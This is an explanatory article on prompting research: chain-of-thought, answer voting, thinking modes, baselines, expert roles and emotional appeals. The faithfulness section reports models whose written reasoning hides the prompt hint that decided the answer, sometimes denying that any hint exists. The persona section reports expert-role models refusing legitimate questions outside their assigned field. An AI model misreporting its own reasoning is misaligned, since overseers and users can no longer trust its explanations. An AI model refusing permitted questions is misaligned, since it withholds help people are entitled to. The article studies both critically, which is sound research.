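Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples and began the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". They then gave the model its own reasoning, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", to get the final answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM gained about as much on GSM8K, from 12.5% to 43.0%.

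Kojima and colleagues compared 16 openings on MultiArith. Only openings that invited reasoning helped, and their accuracy ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%. "Let's think step by step" did best, while plain "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, both close to the baseline.

Some of the study's gains from step-by-step reasoning came from an artificially low baseline. On StrategyQA, the baseline scored 12.7% and step-by-step reasoning scored 54.8%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should score about 50%, so most of the baseline replies cannot have been readable answers. With a different phrase for extracting the answer, the baseline scored 54.3% and step-by-step reasoning 52.3%. The same change cut the gain on a coin-flipping puzzle from 79 points to 34, but it hardly affected the arithmetic results.

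### Taking a vote among several attempts

A model that writes out its working can go wrong at any step, and the error then becomes part of the text from which it continues. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed a simple remedy, which works as follows:

1. Send the same chain-of-thought prompt several times, at a temperature high enough for the working to vary.
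2. Take the final answer from each reply and ignore the working.
3. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Suppose ten attempts at the earlier question about Mia, who buys three packs of 12 pens and gives away 7, come out like this:

| Answer | How the model got there | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3 × 12 − 7 | 4 |
| 43 | Added the 7 pens | 3 |
| 15 | Took 7 pens from every pack | 2 |
| 8 | Added 12 and 3, then took away 7 | 1 |

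The vote returns 29, the correct answer, although the model reached it in only four of ten attempts. Voting works when correct reasoning leads to one answer and mistakes lead to many different ones. On a yes-or-no question, every wrong attempt gives the same answer, so a vote helps only if the model is right more than half the time. With five independent attempts, the majority answer is correct 68% of the time if each attempt has a 60% chance of being right, but only 32% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

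With 40 attempts per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, while that of UL2, a much smaller model, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Forty attempts take about 40 times as much computation as one, so Wang and colleagues suggest 5 or 10, which capture most of the gain. They also found that answers were right more often when a larger share of attempts agreed, so the size of the majority is a rough guide to how far to trust an answer.

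Voting also offset some of the harm that reasoning can do. On RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 84.8% with direct answers, 79.1% with reasoning and 86.3% with reasoning and a vote. The comparison is uneven because the vote used 40 attempts at reasoning, while the direct score used a single answer.

### Where reasoning helps

The broadest evidence comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answers, in 1,218 comparisons. The average gain was 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. For all other tasks together, average accuracy was 56.1% without reasoning and 56.8% with it. Sprague and colleagues do not count this difference as an improvement,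 because reasoning uses more computation and a fair comparison would allow the same amount for direct answers.

Several apparent exceptions turned out to involve calculation or logic. For example, one spatial task mainly required counting steps, and a set of moral questions required the model to make two judgements and combine them.

They also ran their own tests on 14 models and 20 datasets. In the baseline, they asked for an immediate answer and checked that it came early in the reply. Gains from writing out reasoning reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH. It made little or no difference on commonsense questions, reading comprehension and language understanding. Including solved examples in the prompt did not change this pattern.

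On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain from writing out reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's reply. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate. The sign matters only because it indicates calculation. Since it may appear only in the reply, users cannot always rely on it to decide in advance whether to ask for reasoning, but they can usually see whether a question calls for calculation.

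Sprague and colleagues then separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Writing out reasoning helped mainly with carrying out the plan, but results were better still when the model wrote only the plan and an ordinary solver program executed it. For a long calculation, a model that can run code is therefore a better choice than a request to think step by step. The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the gains may not carry over to current reasoning models.

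### Where reasoning hurts

An example from Kojima and colleagues shows how writing out reasoning can make a model get an easy question wrong. The question is where a well-used toy car is likely to be, and the options include a child's room and a house. Asked directly, the model correctly chose the child's room. Asked to think step by step, it wrote that a toy car is likely to be in a child's room and that a child's room is likely to be in a house, and it chose the house. Each step is reasonable, but the correct answer was the most typical place, and the model instead deduced a larger place that contains it. The researchers also saw models reach the right answer to arithmetic problems, then continue with unnecessary steps and change it to a wrong one.

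In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu and colleagues looked systematically for tasks on which writing out reasoning hurts models. They tested models on tasks where thinking in words makes people worse, such as recognising faces. In the original experiments, people who had described a face were 22 to 25 percentage points less likely to identify it correctly later. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a replication in 31 laboratories found a loss of only 4 points when people described the face right after seeing it on video, and a loss near the original size with the original timing.

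Another of these tasks uses an artificial grammar, a method that dates to the psychologist Arthur Reber's 1967 experiments on people. The experimenter invents hidden rules for stringing letters together and shows participants strings that obey them. A simple grammar might require a T, then any number of Ps, then either X or VS, which allows TPX, TPPX and TPPPVS. Participants then judge whether new strings, such as TPPVS or TXP, fit the pattern. People pick up such patterns without being able to state the rules.

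*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how models judged the strings less accurately when they reasoned first, probably because each string in the list provides only a little of the evidence. A model that answers immediately can use all of the evidence, while one that writes down a rule tends to stick to it even if it captures only part of the pattern.

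The same paper reports a case where weakening learned associations helps. Reasoning before answering reduced the models' implicit social bias, meaning stereotyped associations between groups of people and words, by up to 91% in some settings. Reasoning can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the model's first association is the one the user wants.

Results on everyday judgement are mixed in newer models as well. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, found that extended thinking helped with questions where the speaker's meaning differs from the literal reading. It hurt on some trick questions about wording and on simple physics, where the model sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that longer reasoning was associated with more failures on questions about what other people believe or intend.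 Limiting the number of reasoning tokens reduced the problem, which suggests that the association arose partly from the length itself and not only because hard questions lead to long replies.

Too much reasoning can also do harm on tasks that need some. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as the reasoning gets longer. One explanation is that errors add up. If each step is right 98% of the time and the model never corrects itself, all the steps will be right 82% of the time in a ten-step answer and 36% of the time in a fifty-step one. On trivial problems, reasoning models may write tens or hundreds of times more than other models for almost no gain.

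*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites work that supports this explanation and also found that the best length for reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. The paper itself proposes another cause, a limit on how much earlier text a model can reliably attend to. It also cites evidence of the opposite fault, in which models abandon one line of thought after another too soon. In that evidence, wrong replies on difficult tests used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach far more often. A long reply may therefore mean that the model is struggling, and asking it to think for longer will not necessarily help.

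### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

People often read the written reasoning as an explanation of how the model reached its answer, which is partly justified on arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 replies in which LaMDA had solved a GSM8K problem and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. They point out that a right answer from wrong reasoning is much more likely on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, where a model can be right by luck.

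Turpin and colleagues tested this question in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding features to the prompt that favoured a particular answer. For instance, an experimenter can arrange the solved examples so that the right option is always A. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts that the models' answers shifted significantly towards the favoured option, but the models gave other reasons in their written reasoning and did not mention the added features.

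Chen and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on reasoning models, using hints about the answer, typically something like "An expert thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B when the hint is present, the hint very probably influenced it, and its written reasoning counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which reasoning models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" but gave answers that demonstrably depended on one.

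These tests show that written reasoning can leave out a cause of the answer, but the reasoning may still affect the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. Similarly, a person might look at option B first because a friend suggested it, then check it properly. Their explanation would be incomplete if it left out the friend, but they would still have checked the option.

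*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) tests the effect of each written step more directly. It estimates, at each point in the reasoning, the chance that the model will go on to reach the right answer, and counts a step as important if it changes that chance. With thinking mode on, 61% of replies had a high chance of success from the first step, compared with 24% with it off. Replies that went from likely failure to likely success partway through contributed little to the improvement. The written reasoning can still matter, because the estimate at the first step includes the effect of all the reasoning still to come. But the results do mean that many replies contain no single step that determines the answer, even if one sounds decisive.

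The same paper tested the effect of a cue in the prompt by giving Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, 100 questions about who is in the wrong in everyday disputes. With a cue in the prompt, most replies had no reasoning step that noticeably changed the probability of the answer. The cue had in effect already determined the answer, but the model still wrote out its reasoning. One small model and 100 questions are thin evidence, but the result is consistent with the hint tests.

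*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes written reasoning that a model uses to reach its answer from reasoning that someone asks for separately. The first kind can, at best, serve as a partial log of the process. If a user asks why after the model has answered, the explanation is new text and cannot have contributed to the answer.

Readers can therefore treat the steps as a proposed solution and check the sums, facts and logic. This works well for a tax calculation, where a wrong line is visible, but less well for a ranking of job applicants, where the stated reasons may all be plausible and the real influence may be a remark in the prompt about which applicant the manager prefers. To test for this, a user can delete the remark, ask again several times in a fresh conversation and see whether the ranking changes.

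## How much does asking for step-by-step reasoning add to current models?

Studies disagree about which models gain most when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with about 100 billion weights or more, and Kojima and colleagues found that the gain grew with model size. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that such prompts mainly help models that do not reason by default, which tend to be older or smaller.

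The results conflict partly because models changed a good deal between 2022 and 2025. The studies also used different methods to get direct answers, and the method affects which models seem to benefit from step-by-step reasoning.

### Graduate-level questions, 25 attempts each

Meincke and colleagues asked eight models each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, 25 times per condition. One prompt included the instruction "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking. Just provide the answer." The other included "Think step by step."

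| Model | Built-in reasoning | Gain in average accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 13.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 4.4 (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | 3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lack built-in reasoning, gained between 4.4 and 11.7 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 5 to 15 seconds (35% to 600%) to response times in models without built-in reasoning and 10 to 20 seconds (20% to 80%) in reasoning models.

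Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that a model got right in all 25 attempts rose by 10.1 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell by 17.2 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This share can fall while average accuracy rises. Suppose a model gets an easy question right in all 25 attempts and a hard one right in 5. If reasoning changes these counts to 24 and 15, average accuracy rises from 60% to 78%, but the model no longer gets either question right every time.

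In a third condition, Meincke and colleagues posed the question with no instruction about reasoning or format. Most replies then included some brief reasoning before the answer. For models that reason unasked, they found that asking for reasoning had little effect. The gains in the table therefore partly reflect the harm done by forbidding reasoning. A person who types a question into a chatbot would gain less than the table shows by adding "Think step by step."

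### Reasoning in the direct answer

Ariel and colleagues studied what happens when the direct answer contains reasoning. They tested 29 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with up to 35 billion weights. The questions came from GSM8K, the competition problems in MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks. Each model answered under 24 templates, using each template once with "Let's think step by step" in the prompt and once in each of the two baselines. The requested baseline only asked for a bare answer. In the forced baseline, the researchers began the reply with the opening of an answer box and allowed at most 16 more tokens.

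A Qwen3 model was asked what number to multiply 10 by to get the same result as dividing it by 2/3. When told to give only the answer, it first explained how to divide by a fraction and then reached the right answer, 3/2, after 84 tokens. When its reply had to start inside the answer box, it wrote "10 × 3/2", which is wrong. With chain-of-thought prompting, it answered 3/2 again, using 218 tokens.

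When asked for only the answer, models often gave a long reply, which Ariel and colleagues defined as one of more than 16 tokens, the limit in the forced baseline. On average, 43% of a model's replies were long on both mathematics benchmarks, and 32% on BIG-Bench Hard. The share varied widely between models, from 0% to 100% on GSM8K. Even when the prompt forbade showing any working "under any circumstances", models gave long replies a third of the time.

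A long answer can lack reasoning, so an LLM judge, a language model applying a written rubric, checked 2,525 of the requested answers for reasoning steps. It found at least one in 63% of the long answers on GSM8K, 68% on MATH-500 and 44% on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1% of the short answers. Most of the long answers without a reasoning step only added text, such as a restatement of the question.

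This reasoning raised the baseline. On MATH-500 questions where models gave long requested answers, those answers were right 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, the models scored 17.7% in the forced baseline and 46.9% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A model that already reasons in its baseline answers has less to gain from being asked to reason.

### How the baseline changes which model gains more

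The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison between two models. In a hypothetical example, models A and B both score 30% when forced to answer immediately, but only B reasons first when asked for just the answer.

| | Forced accuracy | Requested accuracy | Chain-of-thought accuracy | Gain over forced | Gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 30% | 80% | 50 points | 50 points |
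| Model B | 30% | 70% | 90% | 60 points | 20 points |

Model B gains more than model A against the forced baseline but less against the requested one. Among the 29 real models, changing the baseline reversed the order of 18% to 21% of pairs, depending on the benchmark. Changing only the template reversed 4% to 8%. Rewording the sentence that asked for the final answer reversed 13% of GSM8K pairs under the requested baseline, but 1% under the forced one.

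Using the requested baseline also makes strong models seem to gain less. Across models on MATH-500, each extra point of accuracy under the forced baseline was associated with 1.07 more points of gain over that baseline, compared with only 0.03 for the requested baseline. On GSM8K, models with higher baseline accuracy tended to gain more when the baseline was forced and less when it was requested.

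This could explain part of the conflict between the studies from 2022 and 2025. Wei and colleagues obtained direct answers by showing the model solved examples with bare answers, which makes unrequested reasoning unlikely. Meincke and colleagues asked for the answer alone, but models often reason anyway. The explanation is incomplete, however. Ariel and colleagues also compared models of different sizes from the same series. On MATH-500, the gain grew with size in seven of eight series under the requested baseline but in only four under the forced one, whereas the explanation would predict the opposite.

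The choice of baseline can even change whether a technique seems to help. Ariel and colleagues put five solved GSM8K questions, with answers only, before the question to be answered. On average, these examples lowered accuracy by 5.67 points against the requested baseline but raised it by 2.87 points against the forced baseline. The examples taught the models to reply with a bare answer, and the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. The models therefore lost reasoning that had been helping them under the requested baseline, whereas the forced baseline had already removed it.

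The requested baseline suits someone who will ask a model for short answers, because it matches actual use. The forced baseline is better for finding out how much a model depends on written reasoning. Using the wrong one can lead to worse decisions. Ariel and colleagues simulated a team that could use chain-of-thought for only a third of its models and asked the others for the answer alone. On MATH-500, choosing the models by their forced-baseline gains rather than their requested-baseline gains reduced the gain per chosen model by 13 points.

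### Correcting for unrequested reasoning

The share of long answers allows a rough conversion between the two gains. Let C be accuracy with chain-of-thought and F accuracy in the forced baseline. If long requested answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers, and short ones as accurate as forced answers, then

requested accuracy = w × C + (1 − w) × F

Subtracting this from C gives the gain over the requested baseline:

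corrected gain = (1 − w) × (C − F)

Ariel and colleagues tried this on Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's commercial flagship model, with its reasoning mode switched off. On the 398 MATH-500 questions with numeric answers, it gained 16.0 points over the forced baseline, and 79% of its requested answers were long. The corrected gain is (1 − 0.79) × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain over the requested baseline was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. The model was already reasoning in most of its "direct" answers, so the 2.7-point gain doesn't show that it hardly needs written reasoning.

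On a smaller sample of 100 questions per benchmark, the correction worked well for Qwen4-Max in mathematics and less well on BIG-Bench Hard.

| Benchmark | Share of long answers | Gain over forced | Corrected gain | Measured gain over requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 6.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MATH-500 | 76% | 15.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39% | 16.2 | 9.9 | 8.0 |

Among the 406 possible pairs of the 29 smaller models, the correction cut the number ordered wrongly from 84 to 24 on MATH-500 and from 83 to 48 on GSM8K.

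Correcting for long answers did not help on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Ariel and colleagues had held this benchmark back to test their findings, and changing the baseline again reversed the order of 21% of pairs. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning there, and the judge found a reasoning step in only 20% of answers longer than 16 tokens. Chain-of-thought also added little, with a median gain of 0.7 points, so small differences were enough to change the order. The correction is therefore safest for mathematics, where an answer without reasoning is short.

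The study is also limited to four English benchmarks and one answer format. Six larger models, with up to 675 billion weights, showed similar reversals, but one model per size is too few to establish a trend. The forced baseline can also change more than the amount of reasoning. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely reasoned when asked for the answer alone, yet it scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with that request and 50.7% when the researchers began its reply for it. Something about starting inside the answer box helped, so written reasoning explains little of the gap between its two baselines.

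### What happens when thinking is switched off

Many recent models have a built-in reasoning mode, often called thinking, which a user or developer can switch on or off. When it is on, the model writes its reasoning in a separate part of the output before the visible reply. When it is off, the model omits that part but can still reason in the reply itself, which *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) describes as reasoning leaking into the no-think mode.

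In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in six models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3. They turned thinking off, or to its lowest setting for Gemini-3-Flash, and had an LLM judge look for reasoning steps in the text around the answer. They then repeated the test with the instruction "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning."

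| Type of question | Replies with visible reasoning, thinking off | The same, with the instruction added |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended mathematics | 99.7% | 62% |

The instruction also lowered accuracy on the open-ended questions by about 15 points on average in the models whose thinking can be turned off completely. Accuracy changed much less on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

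The form of a question can affect how often a model shows its reasoning, even when the content stays the same. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numeric answers, rewrote them in two other forms, and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. Visible reasoning appeared in 37% of replies when the model only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct, 87% when it had to choose from a list, and 90% when it had to produce the number itself. Checking a proposed answer may take less working than finding the number.

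Starting the reply for the model lowered accuracy far more than asking for a direct answer did. In the four models that Lei and colleagues tested this way, average accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 83.8% to 32.8%. The format may explain some of that loss, because the researchers scored only the first answer box, and some models left it empty or corrected themselves afterwards.

### Asking for reasoning and switching it on

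A model may reason step by step because the prompt asks it to, or because it has a built-in mode that runs a reasoning process the developer trained into it. In *ReasonLab*, Preet, Lin and Patel (2026) measured the effects of both on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, on subjects from medicine to industrial sensors. They tested eight prompting techniques on twelve models. Five of the techniques asked for reasoning, ranging from "Let me think step by step" to a long template that had the model invent and solve three similar problems first.

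In the eight models that ran without a reasoning mode, those five prompts raised accuracy by 3.92 to 4.69 points from a baseline of 48.3%. The differences between the five were not statistically significant, so the long template had no clear advantage over the short sentence. In four models that already reasoned, all five prompts scored within 0.51 points of the plain prompt. Another technique, having the model write a background document and then answer from it, lowered accuracy by 2.95 points in these models, probably because the document can contain errors that the model then relies on.

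The plain prompt in this comparison asked for only the letter of the answer, but some replies may still have included reasoning. If they did, the four-point gain is an underestimate.

The choice of which answer to score could have changed the result much more than the prompts did. The long template asked for an answer to each invented problem in the same format as the real answer. Preet and colleagues scored the last answer in each reply, but scoring the first would have lowered the template's accuracy from 53.0% to 22.5% and made it by far the worst technique instead of the best.

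Turning on the built-in reasoning mode raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.74 points, from 61.2% to 73.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.10 points, from 68.1% to 70.2%. Preet and colleagues checked that neither model produced reasoning tokens with the mode off, but a model can still reason in its visible reply. GPT-5.4 may not have done this much, since Lei and colleagues found that it usually answered multiple-choice questions without showing any working when thinking was off. Nobody checked Claude Sonnet 4's replies for working, so its gain may be small partly because it was already reasoning with the mode off.

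Raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens improved four models by between 0.48 and 2.10 points, much less than GPT-5.4 gained from switching reasoning mode on. The four models used only 7% to 20% of the larger limit on average.

Other studies also find that how much reasoning mode helps depends on the model and the prompt. In *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025), switching it on added 9.9 points for a Qwen model and 13.0 for Tencent's Hunyuan when the prompt contained only the question. When the prompt also contained misleading information, Qwen gained only 2 or 3 points, and Hunyuan sometimes scored lower with the mode on. Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to use what is in the prompt, including wrong information.

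A model trained to reason can do badly when told not to. In *When Can Large Reasoning Models Save Thinking* (2025), QwQ-32B lost 51.0 points of accuracy when it followed an instruction not to think. Qwen3-32B sometimes reasoned despite the instruction. On GSM8K, those replies were as accurate as its normal ones, at 93.3%, but averaged 735 tokens instead of 4,104, so some of its usual reasoning was evidently unnecessary for school mathematics.

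Asking a model to reason step by step can produce better results than its built-in reasoning mode. In eight models with a switchable reasoning mode, Ariel and colleagues measured average accuracy on GSM8K of 95.5% with a request to think step by step and 84.6% with the mode on. Most of the gap came from models whose reasoning reached the 30,720-token limit, which counted as a wrong answer. On MATH-500, the models that rarely reached the limit did better with the mode on.

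### Do newer models need simpler prompts?

A small study suggests that elaborate reasoning instructions can become harmful as models improve. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on GSM8K: the bare question, the question with a request to think step by step, and the question with strict rules telling the model to act as "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and to use no common sense.

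| Model and number of questions | Bare question | Step-by-step request | Strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.0% | 96.4% | 94.0% |

Khan calls this a "Prompting Inversion", in which the strict rules stop GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions but make GPT-5 read ordinary language too literally. In one problem, Ben's phone is "two times older" than Suzy's, which is one year old. With the simpler request, GPT-5 took this to mean that Ben's phone was two years old, which was the intended reading. With the strict rules, it added two years to the age of Suzy's phone and got three.

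The evidence for a reversal is weak. On GPT-4o, the strict rules led by four questions out of 100, which is within the margin of error of about six points. Part of that lead may also have come from the format, because the scoring program looked first for the words "Final Answer:", which only the strict prompt told models to write. On the full benchmark, the strict rules lowered GPT-5's accuracy by more than the margin of error compared with the simpler request, but Khan ran each prompt only once. It is also unclear which model Khan tested, because the identifier given for GPT-5 is dated October 2024, ten months before the date of the version that Preet and colleagues used.

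The full-benchmark result also doesn't fit the title, since asking GPT-5 to think step by step still raised its score by 2.4 points over a bare question with no limit on answer length. A more cautious reading is that rules written to correct one model's mistakes need retesting on the next model.

### Models that always reason

The gain from reasoning is becoming harder to measure in the strongest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject such requests. Some others, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, still accept them, though Haiku 5.5 does not at its highest effort settings.

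The forced baseline is also unavailable for Fable 5.2, which returns an error if a developer tries to begin its reply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. The requested baseline is still possible but much less meaningful. In Anthropic's tests, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped the previous version, Fable 5.1, from thinking, but it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above, which includes the default setting of high.

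A "direct" answer from such a model may therefore be a single word that follows a long stretch of reasoning. The reasoning is hidden by default, though developers can choose to see a summary. Measuring the length of the visible reply, as Ariel and colleagues did, would miss this reasoning, so an evaluator would also have to count the reasoning tokens. In a comparison between "Answer directly" and "Think step by step", both answers would often involve reasoning.

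Anthropic also warns that several of these models, including Fable 5.2, may refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the reply. To reduce thinking, it advises developers to remove such requests from the prompt and lower the effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into the whole response.

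## Do expert roles, emotional appeals and repeated questions raise accuracy?

Some popular additions to a prompt are telling the model that it is an expert, saying that a career depends on the reply, offering a tip, and pasting the question in twice. None of these adds information about the problem or asks for reasoning. Later tests found that expert roles and emotional appeals rarely make answers more accurate, though a role does change how a model writes. There is stronger evidence for repeating the question, mainly with models that answer without reasoning.

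### Expert roles and accuracy

A persona prompt can be as short as "You are a lawyer," but Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used much longer ones in *ExpertPrompting*. They showed GPT-3.5 three examples of expert descriptions and had it write a new one for each request. For a request to describe the structure of an atom, it wrote more than 100 words about a physicist who knew about protons, electron shells and the nuclear forces. With that description in the prompt, GPT-3.5's answer covered the forces that hold an atom together, which its answer without the description had left out. The description may therefore help partly by outlining the answer.

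GPT-4 then judged 500 pairs of answers, preferring the expert version in 48.5% of cases and the plain version in 23%. The expert answers averaged 138 words and the plain ones 108, and LLM judges are known to favour longer answers. A generic sentence telling the model to imagine being an expert in the field left the length almost unchanged. The judge rated overall quality, and nobody checked the answers against a key, so the study doesn't show that expert roles make answers more accurate.

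Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, measured how roles affect accuracy. They tested 162 roles on nine open models from four families, using 2,410 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and the rest were relationships such as mother or friend. No role significantly raised accuracy compared with having no role. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles that matched the subject of the question did only slightly better than roles that didn't.

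For each question, some role usually led to the right answer, and choosing the best role each time raised accuracy significantly. This would happen even if roles changed answers at random, because someone who guesses ten times on a question with four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once. The gain would be usable only if a program could pick the right role before seeing the answer, and the programs that Zheng and colleagues tried often did no better than choosing at random.

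The Wharton team behind the *Prompting Science* reports found much the same with newer models and harder questions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the researchers gave six models nearly 200 doctoral-level questions from one test and 300 similarly demanding ones from another, covering science, engineering and law. Expert roles did not consistently raise accuracy, and matching the expert to the subject made little difference. The few gains were small and limited to particular models. Telling a model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six.

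Longer role descriptions may reduce accuracy more than shorter ones. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested six open models with descriptions of three lengths in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*. Accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% with no role, 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and 66.3% with the longest. In one example, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, it correctly subtracted the single losing outcome and answered 35/36. When given the role of a mathematics expert, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes.

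Hu and colleagues suggest that a role may shift the model towards following instructions, at the expense of recalling facts. This possible explanation fits some of their own results poorly. Roles raised scores on reasoning questions but lowered them on mathematics, although both need logical steps.

*Principled Personas* (2025) reports better results for expert roles, which often helped or made no difference and only occasionally did harm. However, adding irrelevant details to the role, such as a name or a favourite colour, frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models. The studies therefore disagree about whether the average effect is slightly positive, zero or negative. None of them gives a way to predict which role will help a given model, so an expert role is a poor default for factual questions.

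### What a role does change

Giving a model a role changes its behaviour more than simply rewording the prompt does. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, tested seven models with 162 roles and 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In every model and on every dataset, the results varied more between roles than between paraphrases.

Much of the change that a persona makes to an answer is in style. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in six fields, including medicine, law and finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, without being shown which prompt had produced it.

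| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| One-line expert role | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by a program from a list of 38 | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The roles made answers deeper but less clear, and these effects almost cancel out in the average. Xiao and colleagues wrote the 38 roles to encourage professional terminology, which partly explains both effects. Answers with these roles were also longer and had more caveats.

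Whether that is an improvement depends on the question. For requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, the chosen role scored 4.40, barely above the plain prompt's 4.38. For requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation, the plain prompt scored higher, 4.44 to 4.32. Someone trying to understand inflation mostly wants a clear explanation rather than the caution a patient may want from an expert.

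Hu and colleagues also found that roles improved the form of answers. Qwen wrote two plain sentences when asked for an email requesting feedback on a financial report. When given the role of a writing expert, it added a subject line and three numbered points for the supervisor to comment on, and an LLM judge scored this version 9 out of 10, up from 7. Across the test, long role descriptions improved scores in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from text, but lowered the coding score by 0.65 points out of 10. These figures are rough because the test has only ten questions per category.

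A role can also change whether a model answers at all. In the same study, giving models the role of "Safety Monitor" raised the share of harmful requests they refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. In the Wharton tests, models given an expert role in the wrong field sometimes refused legitimate questions, citing a lack of expertise. On some questions they did so in more than 10 of 25 attempts. A chatbot told to act as a tax adviser may therefore decline reasonable questions about employment law.

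Roles are most useful when the user wants a quality the role implies, such as a teacher's patience or a lawyer's caution. Often it is simpler to ask for that quality directly. "Explain this to a new employee in under 200 words" specifies the audience and the length, unlike "You are an experienced manager."

### Emotional appeals

The best-known claim for emotional appeals is a 115% improvement on 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of tasks chosen to be hard for language models. On its scale, 0 is random guessing and 100 is the level of a human expert. The claim comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), in which Li, Wang and colleagues tested a method they called EmotionPrompt. They wrote 11 sentences based on psychological theories of motivation, including "This is very important to my career", and added them to prompts for six models,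 including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

| Original prompt | Score without an appeal | Average score over the 11 appeals | Score with the best appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
| Written by a program | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The best appeal raised the score by 17% for prompts written by people and by 213% for prompts written by a program, an average of 115%. The 213% figure is so high mainly because the program's prompts did little better than guessing without the appeal, so a gain of five points on a 100-point scale tripled their score.

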